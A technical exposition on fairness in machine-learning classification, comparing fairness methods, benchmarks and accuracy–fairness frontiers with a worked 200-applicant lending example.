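Cruz and Hardt tested the procedure on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey: income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and change of address. Each of these datasets has 0.6 to 2.3 million records. They also tested it on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which has 49,075 records, to predict who will use medical services heavily. The protected attribute was race, with four groups in the census data and three in the medical data.

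Cruz and Hardt used boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression as base models. They combined these with two preprocessing methods (Learning Fair Representations and a "correlation remover") and three training-time methods (FairGBM, plus exponentiated gradient and grid search, both by Agarwal and colleagues). Because not every method works with every base model, there were 20 combinations, including the four unconstrained models. They trained each combination with 50 random choices of settings, which produced 1,000 models per dataset. They also reran the census tasks with only the two largest racial groups, bringing the total to 11,000 models.

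For each dataset, the researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They postprocessed that single model to equalised odds gaps in steps of 0.01, then compared the resulting curve with the other models in their original form on test data. On every dataset, the curve matched or beat all of them, within 95% confidence intervals.

The fairness methods had mostly learned scores as useful as those from ordinary training. On the income task, models trained with exponentiated gradient or FairGBM were fairer and less accurate than ordinary boosted trees. The two clusters barely overlapped before unprocessing but coincided afterward.

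Developers can still have reason to train with a fairness method. The most accurate model on every task was based on boosted trees, but only for income and health insurance was it trained without a fairness method. For commuting time and employment it used the correlation remover, and for change of address it used grid search. Cruz and Hardt reason that these methods must have helped by producing more accurate scores. They suggest that extra computation may be one cause, since some fairness methods do far more of it. Exponentiated gradient, for example, took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees. The result therefore supports applying group thresholds as the last step, to the best scores available, whichever training method produced them.

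The choice of groups affected how large a gap the fairness methods had to reduce. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. For employment and change of address, the two-group gap was below 0.01 without any fairness method, so a small gap on those two tasks is very little evidence that a method works.

### Where group thresholds can fall short

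Hardt and colleagues proved that postprocessing is close to the best possible if the scores are close to the true probabilities, and a later section derives the optimal thresholds. Boosted trees trained on large tables of census data probably produce such scores. If the scores are not close to the true probabilities, the most accurate model need not have the best curve. Woodworth and colleagues constructed counterexamples in 2017, and the 200 applicants provide a simple one. Suppose a second model gives A's upper and middle tiers the same score. Without a constraint it accepts both tiers, so it is 75.5% accurate, the same as the original. To reduce the gap to 0.30, the original rejects A's middle tier, which lowers its accuracy to 72.5%. The second model cannot separate that tier from the upper one, so its best option is to accept B's middle tier instead, which lowers its accuracy to 69.5%.

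Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their models, but they note that the medical dataset may be small enough for scores to differ more from the true probabilities. The results on that dataset were also the most uncertain. They did not test image or text data.

Their finding that group thresholds perform best also depends on using each person's group at decision time, which the law may forbid. An attribute-blind classifier that uses only an applicant's tier must accept applicants in the same tier at the same rate, whatever their group. For the 200 applicants, it can close the demographic parity gap only by accepting the upper and lower tiers at the same rate, which limits its accuracy to 51.5%, compared with 66.5% for group thresholds. The finding therefore doesn't help a lender who may not use the attribute, and a blind method that is 15 percentage points less accurate than group thresholds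 may still be the best method available to that lender.

Postprocessing can use each person's group directly (attribute-aware) or estimate it from other features (blind). *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compares the two. Attribute-aware models were generally more accurate but less fair before postprocessing. In most cases they were fairer afterwards, because they predicted group membership better. The blind version can also be harder to tune. In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024), an attribute-aware classifier typically becomes steadily fairer as its setting increases, so a binary search finds the right value quickly. A blind one may not, so the search may have to cover a grid of values.

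Careless fitting can also undo the advantage. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied group thresholds from the Fairlearn software package to logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees with default settings, in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to student grades. The thresholds narrowed the demographic parity gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and domain where it started above 0.2, but widened it in three of the four where it started below 0.05.

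These failures contradict Cruz and Hardt less than they seem to. Narla chose the thresholds on the models' training data, where an overfitted model's scores look better than they are, while Cruz and Hardt used separate validation data. All five failures at large gaps disappeared under one of two checks, requiring a minimum group size or fitting the thresholds on held-out data. Two of the eight evaluations also used the same law school records, so the evidence is weaker than eight independent evaluations would provide.

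### Benchmarks with shared data and different base models

Earlier benchmarks concentrated on a more basic difference, in how researchers had prepared the data for each method. For *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) built a common pipeline so that every algorithm received the same data, splits and measures. The fairness methods included Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, Kamishima and colleagues' penalty, and a preprocessing method by Feldman and colleagues that works with any classifier. The five datasets ranged from 118 firefighters seeking promotion to the Adult census records. Every algorithm ran on ten random splits, with two thirds of the records used for training.

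No algorithm came out ahead on either accuracy or fairness. Results varied surprisingly from split to split. For the firefighter data, the small test set helps explain this, since one decision among about 39 people changes accuracy by 2.6 points. Data preparation also mattered. When Feldman and colleagues' method used a support vector machine, accuracy was consistently higher if the data recorded race as two categories instead of several, but this made no difference with most other classifiers. *FFB* (2023), a later benchmark of training-time methods, standardises preprocessing and splits because small variations in either can noticeably change performance.

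Using the same data for every method removes one source of confusion, but the base models and tolerances still differ. The finding that no method dominates is what Cruz and Hardt would expect from models in their original form, because a more accurate model and a fairer one often can't be ranked until both have been unprocessed. Friedler and colleagues described postprocessing but did not include it in their experiments.

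Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), a team at the credit-reporting company Experian, instead set a minimum level of fairness. In *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, they compared 28 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method on three real datasets and four synthetic ones. To turn scores into decisions, they tried both a threshold of 0.5 and one that accepted about 20% of people. They then looked for the most accurate model in which one group's acceptance rate was at least 80% of the other's.

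Reaching that level typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points compared with the most accurate unconstrained model. The exception was a dataset of Titanic passengers, where the task was to predict survival and the protected attribute was gender. Accuracy there fell by 13 points under one decision rule and 16 under the other. Logistic regression with a covariance constraint was the most accurate model to reach the level in 9 of 16 combinations of dataset and decision rule.

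These figures show how much accuracy someone choosing a model would lose by picking the best fair model instead of the best model of any kind. They do not measure the effect of the fairness methods themselves, because the two models in each comparison may be of different types. Jones and colleagues also left out postprocessing, the method that most needed testing.

They summarised each method with a score called fair efficiency. It averages predictive performance and fairness separately over all values of the fairness setting λ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averages fairness over all decision thresholds as well, and combines the two results:

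fair efficiency = 2PF / (P + F)

where P is the average performance and F the average fairness. The average over λ causes trouble. Suppose a method has a performance of 0.6 throughout, and its fairness is 0.60 for λ below 0.9 and 0.95 above. F is then 0.635 and the score 0.62. If the developer relabels λ so that the change happens at 0.5, F becomes 0.775 and the score 0.68, although exactly the same models are available. Agarwal and colleagues' method scored poorly in the study, and Jones and colleagues attribute this to fairness that peaked within a small range of λ. A user who picked a value in that range would not have been affected.

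### Decisions or scores

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten fairness methods using the same base model, a neural network. It lists four other differences that can make methods incomparable: the stage at which a method acts, how it defines the groups, which fairness measure it targets, and whether its output is a decision or a score. Its tables report the best performance each method reached under fixed limits on unfairness, which also addresses differences in how much unfairness the methods tolerate. Unfairness is measured as the largest relative deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate. If a lender accepts 50% of group A and 20% of an equally large group B, the overall rate is 35% and the violation is 0.43, although the gap between the groups is 0.30.

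The type of output made the largest difference. For yes-or-no decisions on the health insurance task, with groups defined by combinations of attributes, Cruz and Hardt's thresholds were 78.3% accurate under the strictest limit and 78.8% under the two looser ones. The unconstrained network was also 78.8% accurate, and exponentiated gradient was 72.3% accurate. When Defrance and colleagues evaluated scores instead, using AUC, the order reversed. Thresholds had an AUC of about 69%, compared with 81.2% for both the unconstrained network and one training-time penalty from their own group.

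Thresholds score poorly on AUC because they replace a ranking with two categories. The lender's original scores have an AUC of 0.79. If the lender passes on only the resulting decisions, 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, the AUC falls to 0.76, even though every applicant receives the same answer. That loss matters to a doctor who wants to see a patient's risk score, but it is irrelevant to an automated decision. The AUC comparison is therefore not evidence against Cruz and Hardt's result, which concerns decisions.

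Defrance and colleagues also questioned the accuracy figure. One of their datasets covers 856 students and records both people's guesses about whether each student would succeed and what actually happened. The researchers trained every model on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate, as usual, when tested against further guesses, but more accurate when tested against the real outcomes. The methods with the best trade-off when tested against guesses did worse when tested against real outcomes. This is one small dataset, but no adjustment for base models or tolerances could have revealed the reversal, because it comes from errors in the labels.

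### The effect of tuning

A base model can also be weak because nobody tuned it. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) measured how much of the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness comes from tuning. They first trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings, such as layer sizes and learning rates, and kept the most accurate. They then trained fair versions in two ways. The quick way reused the best ordinary network's settings and tried ten values of λ. The full way tried all ten values with each of the 96 settings, for a total of 960 models, and chose the fairest one that was at least as accurate as the best ordinary network on development data.

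The table gives test results for adversarial training, one of their two fairness methods. The gaps are demographic parity gaps. HHP is a set of health records for 171,070 patients.

| Dataset, attribute | Ordinary: accuracy, gap | Only λ tuned: accuracy, gap | Everything tuned: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 68.8%, 0.145 | 68.8%, 0.045 | 69.4%, 0.026 |
| Adult, gender | 85.4%, 0.184 | 85.2%, 0.120 | 85.6%, 0.149 |
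| Bank, age | 89.7%, 0.010 | 89.7%, 0.005 | 89.7%, 0.008 |
| HHP, age | 86.0%, 0.397 | 85.5%, 0.308 | 86.4%, 0.389 |

With full tuning, the fair network was at least as accurate as the ordinary one on all four datasets, and its gap was smaller. Islam and colleagues give two explanations. A fairness penalty can reduce overfitting, which was most severe on COMPAS. Many networks also make about the same number of errors but on different people, so a developer can choose one whose errors are spread more evenly.

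Full tuning succeeded most clearly on COMPAS, where it improved both accuracy and fairness. On Adult and HHP, it preserved accuracy partly by accepting less fairness. Tuning only λ on HHP lowered accuracy by half a point but cut the gap by 0.089, while full tuning cut it by just 0.008. Comparing results at such different tolerances is the second of Cruz and Hardt's two errors. The full search also covered ten times as many models as the ordinary network's search did. This could account for the COMPAS gain of 0.6 points, which amounts to about nine people in a test set of roughly 1,440. Still, a developer who tunes only λ is likely to overstate how much accuracy is lost to fairness.

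On images, a well-tuned ordinary model rivals most fairness methods. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared ordinary training with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets, using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. They tuned the optimiser, learning rate and other settings separately for each method and dataset. The choice of optimiser and pretrained weights clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, while network depth and batch size mattered less. Studies that use the same settings for every method may therefore favour whichever method those settings suit.

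Tan and colleagues chose the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy observed for each group. They preferred a model from each rival method that was more accurate for both groups. The table shows some results for CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair and the groups were men and women. The last two columns are scores out of 100, where 100 means no gap.

| Training | Accuracy | Difference in accuracy between groups | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
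|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, tuned | 86.6 | 6.8 | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| RandAugment | 86.7 | 6.8 | 81.7 | 67.4 |
| GapReg | 85.6 | 5.9 | 93.9 | 75.9 |
| MCDP | 80.3 | 7.5 | 89.6 | 93.1 |
| OxonFair | 86.5 | 6.9 | 78.1 | 65.1 |

RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and was not designed for fairness, raised overall performance on all seven datasets and never lowered it for the worse-off group. Tan and colleagues recommend trying such augmentation before any specialised method. But the gap between the groups grew slightly on five of the seven datasets, because the better-off group often gained more. Whether this result is fairer depends on whether the aim is to help the worse-off group or to close the gap.

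The same choice explains why GapReg, which penalises the gap during training, gets little credit. It lost one point of accuracy on CelebA and raised the equalised odds score by 12. Both groups lost some accuracy, and Tan and colleagues class such results as undesirable because they want fairness that harms neither group. A developer who must meet an equalised odds target might still accept that loss. Tuned ordinary training is therefore a strong alternative when both groups must keep their accuracy, but a much weaker one when the gap in error rates has to shrink.

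The benchmark does not settle whether group thresholds work as well on images as on tables. OxonFair, a postprocessing method, made the CelebA gaps slightly worse. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with age as the protected attribute, it raised the equalised odds score from 86.8 to 99.3 with almost no change in AUC. However, only 14% of the lesions are malignant, and a classifier that called nearly all of them harmless would also have almost no gap. AUC would not reveal this, because it depends on the classifier's scores rather than its decisions. A direct test would be to postprocess the best image model to a series of fixed gaps and compare the accuracy of its decisions with that of the other methods, as Cruz and Hardt did for census data.

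## Frontiers computed from confusion matrices

A confusion matrix counts a classifier's decisions by predicted and actual outcome. With one matrix for each group, a researcher can calculate accuracy and the gaps between groups using simple arithmetic. The researcher can then search possible matrices for the best combination of accuracy and fairness without choosing a training method. It is hard to decide which matrices to allow, because many that add up correctly could not come from any classifier built from the available data.

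### Accuracy and gaps from four rates

The lender's most accurate rule, which accepts everyone above 0.5, has these matrices. The true negative rate is the share of negative applicants whom the lender rejects.

| Group | Positive, accepted | Positive, rejected | Negative, accepted | Negative, rejected | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 4 | 22 | 16 | 58/62 = 0.935 | 16/38 = 0.421 |
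| B | 16 | 19 | 4 | 61 | 16/35 = 0.457 | 61/65 = 0.938 |

No rule can change how many people in each group are positive, so the four rates determine everything else. Writing TPR and TNR for the two kinds of rate,

accuracy = (62 TPR(A) + 38 TNR(A) + 35 TPR(B) + 65 TNR(B)) / 200

demographic parity gap = |0.62 TPR(A) + 0.38 (1 − TNR(A)) − 0.35 TPR(B) − 0.65 (1 − TNR(B))|

equalised odds gap = |TPR(A) − TPR(B)| + |TNR(A) − TNR(B)|

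The last formula is the version Chai and colleagues use. For the lender's rule, the formulas reproduce the earlier accuracy of 151/200, demographic parity gap of 0.60 and equalised odds gap of 1.00. Apart from the absolute values, each formula is a weighted sum of the rates. Finding the highest accuracy at a given gap is therefore a convex problem with four unknowns, which standard software solves easily.

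### FACT's model-agnostic frontier

Kim and colleagues call the two matrices together a fairness-confusion tensor, which gives their diagnostic tool, FACT, its name. They divide all eight counts by the number of people and write them as a list, z. For the lender, z is (58, 4, 22, 16, 16, 19, 4, 61)/200. Their basic problem is to minimise

(c · z)² + λ‖Az‖²

Here c · z is the sum of the four error entries, which is 49/200, or 24.5%, for the lender. Each row of A encodes a fairness condition, and its product with z is zero when z satisfies that condition. λ sets the weight of these conditions. The entries of z cannot be negative, and each group must keep its true numbers of actual positives and negatives. Varying λ traces what Kim and colleagues call the model-agnostic frontier.

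These restrictions allow a perfect predictor. Its equalised odds gap is zero, so the lender's frontier for equalised odds is flat at 100% accuracy. It accepts 62 people from A and 35 from B. Closing that demographic parity gap takes 27 wrong decisions, so the demographic parity frontier falls to 86.5%.

Kim and colleagues recognise that such figures are unattainable and tell readers to interpret the frontier relative to the Bayes error, the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier. They estimate this error at about 0.12 for the Adult dataset, based on the many models other researchers had tried on it, so a point on the frontier with no loss corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%.

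This correction gives the frontier a realistic starting point, but the corrected frontier is still not a limit on accuracy. The lender's Bayes error is 24.5%, so the correction subtracts the frontier's losses from 75.5%. The corrected frontier shows no loss of accuracy at a demographic parity gap of 0.30 and a loss of 13.5 points at a gap of zero. The best rules actually lose 3 points and 9 points, so the corrected frontier is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

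FACT also scales the usual measures of unfairness by population shares. Its row for demographic parity multiplies the gap by both groups' shares of the population, so the lender's gap of 0.60 becomes 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Its row for equal opportunity multiplies the difference in true positive rates by the shares of the population that are positive members of A and of B, so the lender's difference of 0.48 becomes 0.026. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021) object in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* that these weights let the make-up of the dataset bias the measure.

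The effect is large on Adult, where women who earn more than $50,000 make up about 4% of the records and men who earn that much about 21%. Even the largest possible difference in true positive rates, 1, would count as less than 0.01 in FACT's units. Kim and colleagues conclude from their frontier that accuracy on Adult starts to fall only when the fairness gap is below 0.01. That gap is also in FACT's units, so their conclusion does not mean that the groups' rates can come within one percentage point of each other without reducing accuracy.

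FACT can impose several fairness conditions at once, which shows whether adding a condition lowers accuracy further. In an experiment with two synthetic datasets, imposing equalised odds and demographic parity together reduced the best attainable accuracy by more than 60%. On one dataset it fell to 0.392, on a scale where 1 is the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

This figure is too low to be a true limit. Chai and colleagues prove that when the groups have different rates of positive outcomes, a classifier can meet both conditions exactly only if TPR + TNR = 1. It then accepts people with positive and negative outcomes at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about the outcome, and it can do no better than giving everyone the same answer. For the lender, the best constant answer is to reject all 200 applicants, which is right 51.5% of the time. With two classes, one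 of the two constant answers is always right at least half the time.

### The frontier of one trained classifier

Kim and colleagues compute a more realistic frontier by starting from one trained classifier and allowing only the rates that random changes to its decisions can produce. The developer may reject a random share of the people the classifier accepted and accept a random share of those it rejected, with different shares for each group. On a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate, the reachable points for a group fill a parallelogram. Its corners are rejecting everyone, accepting everyone, the classifier itself, and the classifier with every decision reversed. Hardt and colleagues used the same parallelograms to make the groups' rates exactly equal, while FACT also allows the gap between them to be only partly reduced.

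On the Adult dataset, Kim and colleagues compared this model-specific frontier with ordinary classifiers and three fairness methods. The preprocessing method, FGP, had the best trade-off. Zafar and colleagues' training-time method and Hardt and colleagues' postprocessing method lost accuracy sooner. Kim and colleagues also used FACT to postprocess the ordinary classifiers. The resulting classifiers were almost as accurate as the originals and had smaller fairness gaps than those produced by Hardt and colleagues' method.

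Those smaller gaps are surprising because a method that makes the rates exactly equal leaves no gap on the data used to fit it, so any remaining gap must come from testing on different data. Chai and colleagues describe FACT as choosing its random changes on the test data, which would give it an unfair advantage. A point inside a group's parallelogram on the test data may also lie outside the one from the training data, where no changes chosen during training could reach it. When Chai and colleagues fitted FACT on training data instead, most of its advantage on Adult disappeared. It was 82.9% accurate with an equalised odds gap of 0.10, compared with 82.1% and 0.11 for Hardt and colleagues' method.

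### Why other methods land beyond it

Random changes don't use the scores, so they are as likely to reject someone the classifier scored at 0.99 as someone it scored at 0.51. If the lender reduces the demographic parity gap to 0.30 by rejecting 30 random people among the 80 accepted from A, accuracy falls to 68.8%. Rejecting the 30 people in the middle tier instead gives 72.5%. At a gap of zero, the best random changes give 62.0% accuracy and the best thresholds give 66.5%.

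Chai and colleagues prove a general version of this for equalised odds. Their proof uses each group's ROC curve, which shows the true and false positive rates at every threshold. It assumes that the curve is concave, so each further increase in false positives brings a smaller increase in true positives. The proof starts from any solution that random changes can reach and lowers both groups' false positive rates by the same amount until one group reaches its ROC curve. This does not change the true positive rates or the difference between the false positive rates, so the gap stays the same, but the classifier wrongly accepts fewer people.

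In the two-group example, randomly changing the classifier's decisions can close the equalised odds gap at a true positive rate of 0.66 and a false positive rate of 0.41, with 62.4% accuracy. The step in the proof lowers the false positive rate to 0.31 and raises accuracy to 67.3%. Choosing thresholds directly, with some random mixing between them, reaches 68.1%. A method that lands beyond FACT's model-specific frontier has therefore done better than random changes to one classifier's decisions, but it has not broken any limit on fair classification.

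Jang and colleagues replaced the random changes with group-specific thresholds and obtained a better frontier. Chai and colleagues similarly added the ROC curves to FACT's frontier, but several methods still did better than the resulting frontier. A trained model's ROC curves limit only what thresholds can achieve with that model's scores, and a retrained model can rank people differently.

### A convex reformulation

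Chai and colleagues do not tie their frontier to one model's scores, because they want it to cover a whole network structure. For each permitted gap ε, they choose the four rates that maximise accuracy subject to these conditions:

- The gap is at most ε.
- Every rate is between 0 and 1.
- Overall accuracy is no higher than ordinary training achieves.
- Accuracy within each group is no higher than ordinary training achieves for that group.

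For the last condition, they train the network once on everyone and once on the group alone, and use whichever version is more accurate for the group. They repeat the training from several random starting points to approximate the best accuracy the network can reach. They take each group's size and share of positive people from the test data. Solving the problem for evenly spaced values of ε gives the frontier.

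The two caps on accuracy assume that fairness training never improves accuracy, either overall or within a group. This assumption is reasonable when the scores are the true probabilities, but less safe with limited data. In Islam and colleagues' experiment on COMPAS, the fully tuned fair network was slightly more accurate than the best ordinary one. A cap taken from the ordinary network would therefore have been too low, and the fair network could have been beyond this frontier too.

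Chai and colleagues computed frontiers for Adult, COMPAS and CelebA. The CelebA task was to predict whether a face was labelled attractive. The equalised odds frontiers were almost flat, which they interpret as a sign that the trade-off between accuracy and equalised odds is not inherent. They reason that a difference in error rates can be closed without making more errors. For demographic parity, they report that accuracy falls noticeably as the permitted gap shrinks.

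They also propose a training method that keeps a trained network fixed except for its last layer, gives that layer a separate constant for each group, and adjusts the layer to maximise accuracy minus λ times the gap. If only the constants change, the method is the same as setting a separate threshold for each group. The table gives accuracy and equalised odds gaps, averaged over three runs.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA |
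|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.6%, 0.39 | 85.2%, 0.21 | 82.7%, 0.26 |
| Random changes (FACT) | 62.4%, 0.07 | 82.9%, 0.10 | 80.9%, 0.12 |
| Group thresholds | 63.6%, 0.02 | 82.1%, 0.03 | 80.8%, 0.05 |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.9%, 0.01 | 83.5%, 0.03 | 81.5%, 0.03 |

Retraining gave the best results of the three fairness methods, although its advantage over thresholds was small on COMPAS, and on Adult the accuracy of thresholds varied by more than a point between runs. The table also raises doubts about the flat frontiers, which are too high unless much better methods are still to be found. Even the retrained networks were 1.1 to 1.7 points less accurate than ordinarily trained ones, and they had not closed the gap completely. Chai and colleagues separately estimate that closing it completely with their method would lower accuracy by 1.3 points on COMPAS, 2.9 on CelebA and 4.4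 on Adult, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for positive and negative people in both groups.

### Testing the bound on the 200 applicants

The lender's most accurate rule makes 74 correct decisions about group A and 77 about group B. No rule based on tier and group can do better in either group, so in this example the caps on accuracy are exactly right. The following rates satisfy every condition in the reformulation:

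| Group | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43/62 = 0.694 | 31/38 = 0.816 | 50 | 74 |
| B | 31/35 = 0.886 | 46/65 = 0.708 | 50 | 77 |

The demographic parity gap is zero and accuracy is still 75.5%, so the bound shows no loss. But the lender can reach at most 66.5% accuracy at that gap.

No rule can produce these rates, because the tiers do not predict repayment well enough. The lender would have to accept 50 people from A of whom 43 repay, but the best 50 are those in the upper tier, and on average only 40 of them will. In B, it would need 31 of the 50 people accepted to repay, but the two best tiers contain only 25 who will. The conditions limit how many errors the lender makes in each group, but not which kind. With 26 errors in A, the lender could accept as few as 36 people, if every error is a wrong rejection, or as many as 88,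 if every error is a wrong acceptance. With 23 errors in B, it could accept between 12 and 58. These ranges overlap, so the bound allows equal acceptance rates without any additional errors.

For demographic parity, the bound shows a loss only if the groups' shares of positive labels differ by more than the sum of the two groups' error rates. On Adult, the shares differ by about 0.20. The ordinary network's error is 14.8% and men make up about two thirds of the records, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.22. The formula as written would therefore give a flat demographic parity frontier on Adult as well, so it does not explain the noticeable fall that Chai and colleagues describe.

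The bound is just as loose for equalised odds. A true positive rate of 0.698 and a true negative rate of 0.809 in both groups again give 74 and 77 correct decisions, so the frontier is flat at 75.5%. But the lender's best rule with no equalised odds gap is 68.1% accurate, a real loss of 7.4 points. A flat frontier is therefore very weak evidence that equalised odds can be achieved without losing accuracy.

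Judging a fairness method by its distance from the frontier can be misleading. At a demographic parity gap of zero, the lender's best possible rule appears to fall nine points short. A developer who trusted the bound would blame the method and keep looking for a better one, although none exists for these applicants.

### Which rates the scores can produce

Wang and colleagues point out that FACT omits the condition that a classifier's rates must be ones that some rule based on people's features could produce. The condition is needed because a classifier has information about a person's outcome only through that person's features. The gap between what FACT allows and what classifiers can achieve is greatest when the features are unrelated to both outcome and group. Every classifier then accepts people with positive and negative outcomes from both groups at the same rate, yet FACT's restrictions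 would still allow a perfect predictor. When Wang and colleagues left the condition out of their own calculation, the highest accuracy was very close to 100% at every level of equalised odds.

If the features take only a few values, the condition is easy to write down. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the shares of A's upper, middle and lower tiers that the lender accepts, each between 0 and 1. Then

TPR(A) = (40a₁ + 18a₂ + 4a₃) / 62

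TNR(A) = 1 − (10a₁ + 12a₂ + 16a₃) / 38

For B, with shares b₁, b₂ and b₃,

TPR(B) = (16b₁ + 9b₂ + 10b₃) / 35

TNR(B) = 1 − (4b₁ + 21b₂ + 40b₃) / 65

The unknowns are now the six shares, and finding the highest accuracy at a given gap is a linear program. The table compares its solutions with the other frontiers for the same applicants. The accuracies for the model-agnostic frontier are those before any correction for the Bayes error.

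| Frontier | Rates allowed | Accuracy at no demographic parity gap | Accuracy at no equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, model-agnostic | Any that add up | 86.5% | 100% |
| Chai and colleagues | Any within the caps on accuracy | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| With the condition from Wang and colleagues | Those the tiers can produce | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, model-specific | Random changes to the most accurate rule | 62.0% | 62.4% |

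A lender could use only the third row as a target, because some rule reaches that accuracy and none exceeds it. The first two rows give accuracies that no algorithm can reach, and the last gives one that an ordinary set of group thresholds would exceed.

The calculation for the third row needs every combination of features and its chance of a positive outcome. The lender has six combinations of tier and group, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features, and a continuous feature such as income makes it infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the exact condition with a series of inequalities, calculated from an estimate of how likely each outcome and group is given a person's features. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that group-specific thresholds on the outcome probabilities trace the frontier over all decision rules, however developers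 build the algorithm. A usable frontier therefore depends on how well researchers can estimate those probabilities.

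## The best trade-off the data allow, estimated from class probabilities

A class probability is a person's chance of a positive outcome given the features available to a classifier. For the loan applicants, these probabilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Anyone who knows each person's class probability and group can calculate the highest accuracy any classifier could reach at a given level of unfairness. This limit is the same for trees, regressions and neural networks, so researchers can use it as a common standard for comparing them. Researchers have to estimate the probabilities, however, and for most data they need a model to do so.

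### Why the best rule is a threshold for each group

If a person has class probability η, accepting them is correct with probability η and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − η. Accepting rather than rejecting them therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2η − 1, which is negative when η is below 0.5. It also changes the demographic parity gap. If group A has the higher acceptance rate, accepting someone from A widens the gap and accepting someone from B narrows it.

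Let λ be the accuracy that the lender will give up per unit of gap, and look for the rule that minimises

error + λ × (acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B)

Among N people, accepting one from group A lowers the error by (2η − 1)/N and raises A's acceptance rate by 1/(N·p_A), where p_A is A's share of the population. The lender should therefore accept this person if 2η − 1 is greater than λ/p_A. The same reasoning for B completes the rule:

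- accept from A if η > 1/2 + λ/(2p_A)
- accept from B if η > 1/2 − λ/(2p_B)

No rule with the same gap can be more accurate, because its total would then be lower than the minimum.

*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) derived such thresholds by treating fairness as a second prediction task, guessing a person's group, at which the classifier should do badly. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) reached the explicit formula through the 1933 Neyman–Pearson lemma, which describes how a statistical test can detect as many real effects as possible at a fixed rate of false alarms. Here accuracy replaces detections and the gap replaces false alarms. One corollary in the paper's 2024 version omits the 2 in the demographic parity shift, but its general formula includes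 it, as does the formula in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024).

In the two-group example, each group is half the population, so the thresholds are 0.5 + λ for A and 0.5 − λ for B.

| λ | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Accepted, A | Accepted, B | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.4 | 80 | 20 | 75.5% | 0.60 |
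| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.3 | 50 | 20 | 72.5% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 66.5% | 0 |

A's middle tier changes from acceptance to rejection at λ = 0.1, and B's changes from rejection to acceptance at λ = 0.2. At each of these values, the tier that changes is exactly at its threshold, so accepting or rejecting its members gives the same total. The lender can then accept a random share of that tier to reach any gap between the values in two rows. For example, accepting a random half of B's middle tier gives 69.5% accuracy at a gap of 0.15. Zeng and colleagues avoid such ties in their main results by assuming that class probabilities vary continuously, and cover the randomised case in an appendix.

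The value of λ at a tie is also the slope of the frontier. Narrowing the gap from 0.60 to 0.30 lowers accuracy by 0.1 × 0.30, or three percentage points, and closing the rest lowers it by 0.2 × 0.30, or six. Zeng and colleagues prove that for demographic parity and similar measures the slope never decreases as the gap shrinks, so each further reduction of the same size loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. Menon and Williamson prove the same for differences between rates, but their proof does not cover the ratio of acceptance rates that the 80% rule uses.

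All of the lost accuracy comes from people whose decisions change, so little accuracy is lost when changing a few borderline decisions is enough to narrow the gap. Menon and Williamson stress that this trade-off is inherent to the problem, not the technique.

For equal opportunity, accepting a person from A raises the group's true positive rate in proportion to η, so the adjustment depends on η as well:

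- accept from A if η > 1/(2 − λ/p_A1)
- accept from B if η > 1/(2 + λ/p_B1)

Here p_A1 is the share of the whole population that is in A and positive, 62/200 = 0.31, and p_B1 is the same share for B, 35/200 = 0.175. At λ = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.74 for A and 0.32 for B. The lender rejects A's middle tier, which lowers the equal opportunity gap from 0.48 to 0.19 at 72.5% accuracy.

Closing the rest of the gap requires λ = 0.2325, where A's threshold reaches 0.8. The lender then accepts a random 71% of A's upper tier and is 68.1% accurate. The best way to close the gap here is to reject some of the strongest applicants in A, whereas under demographic parity it was to accept more of group B. Accepting part of B's middle tier instead would lower accuracy by less than an additional 0.02 points, so a lender could reasonably prefer that.

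### A bound from unequal base rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit that needs no class probabilities at all. If a classifier has no demographic parity gap, then

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |share positive in A − share positive in B|

A classifier that accepts 50% of a group in which 62% are positive must misclassify at least 12% of that group. If it also accepts 50% of a group in which 35% are positive, it must misclassify at least 15% of that second group. These two minimum error rates add up to at least 27% for any acceptance rate the groups share.

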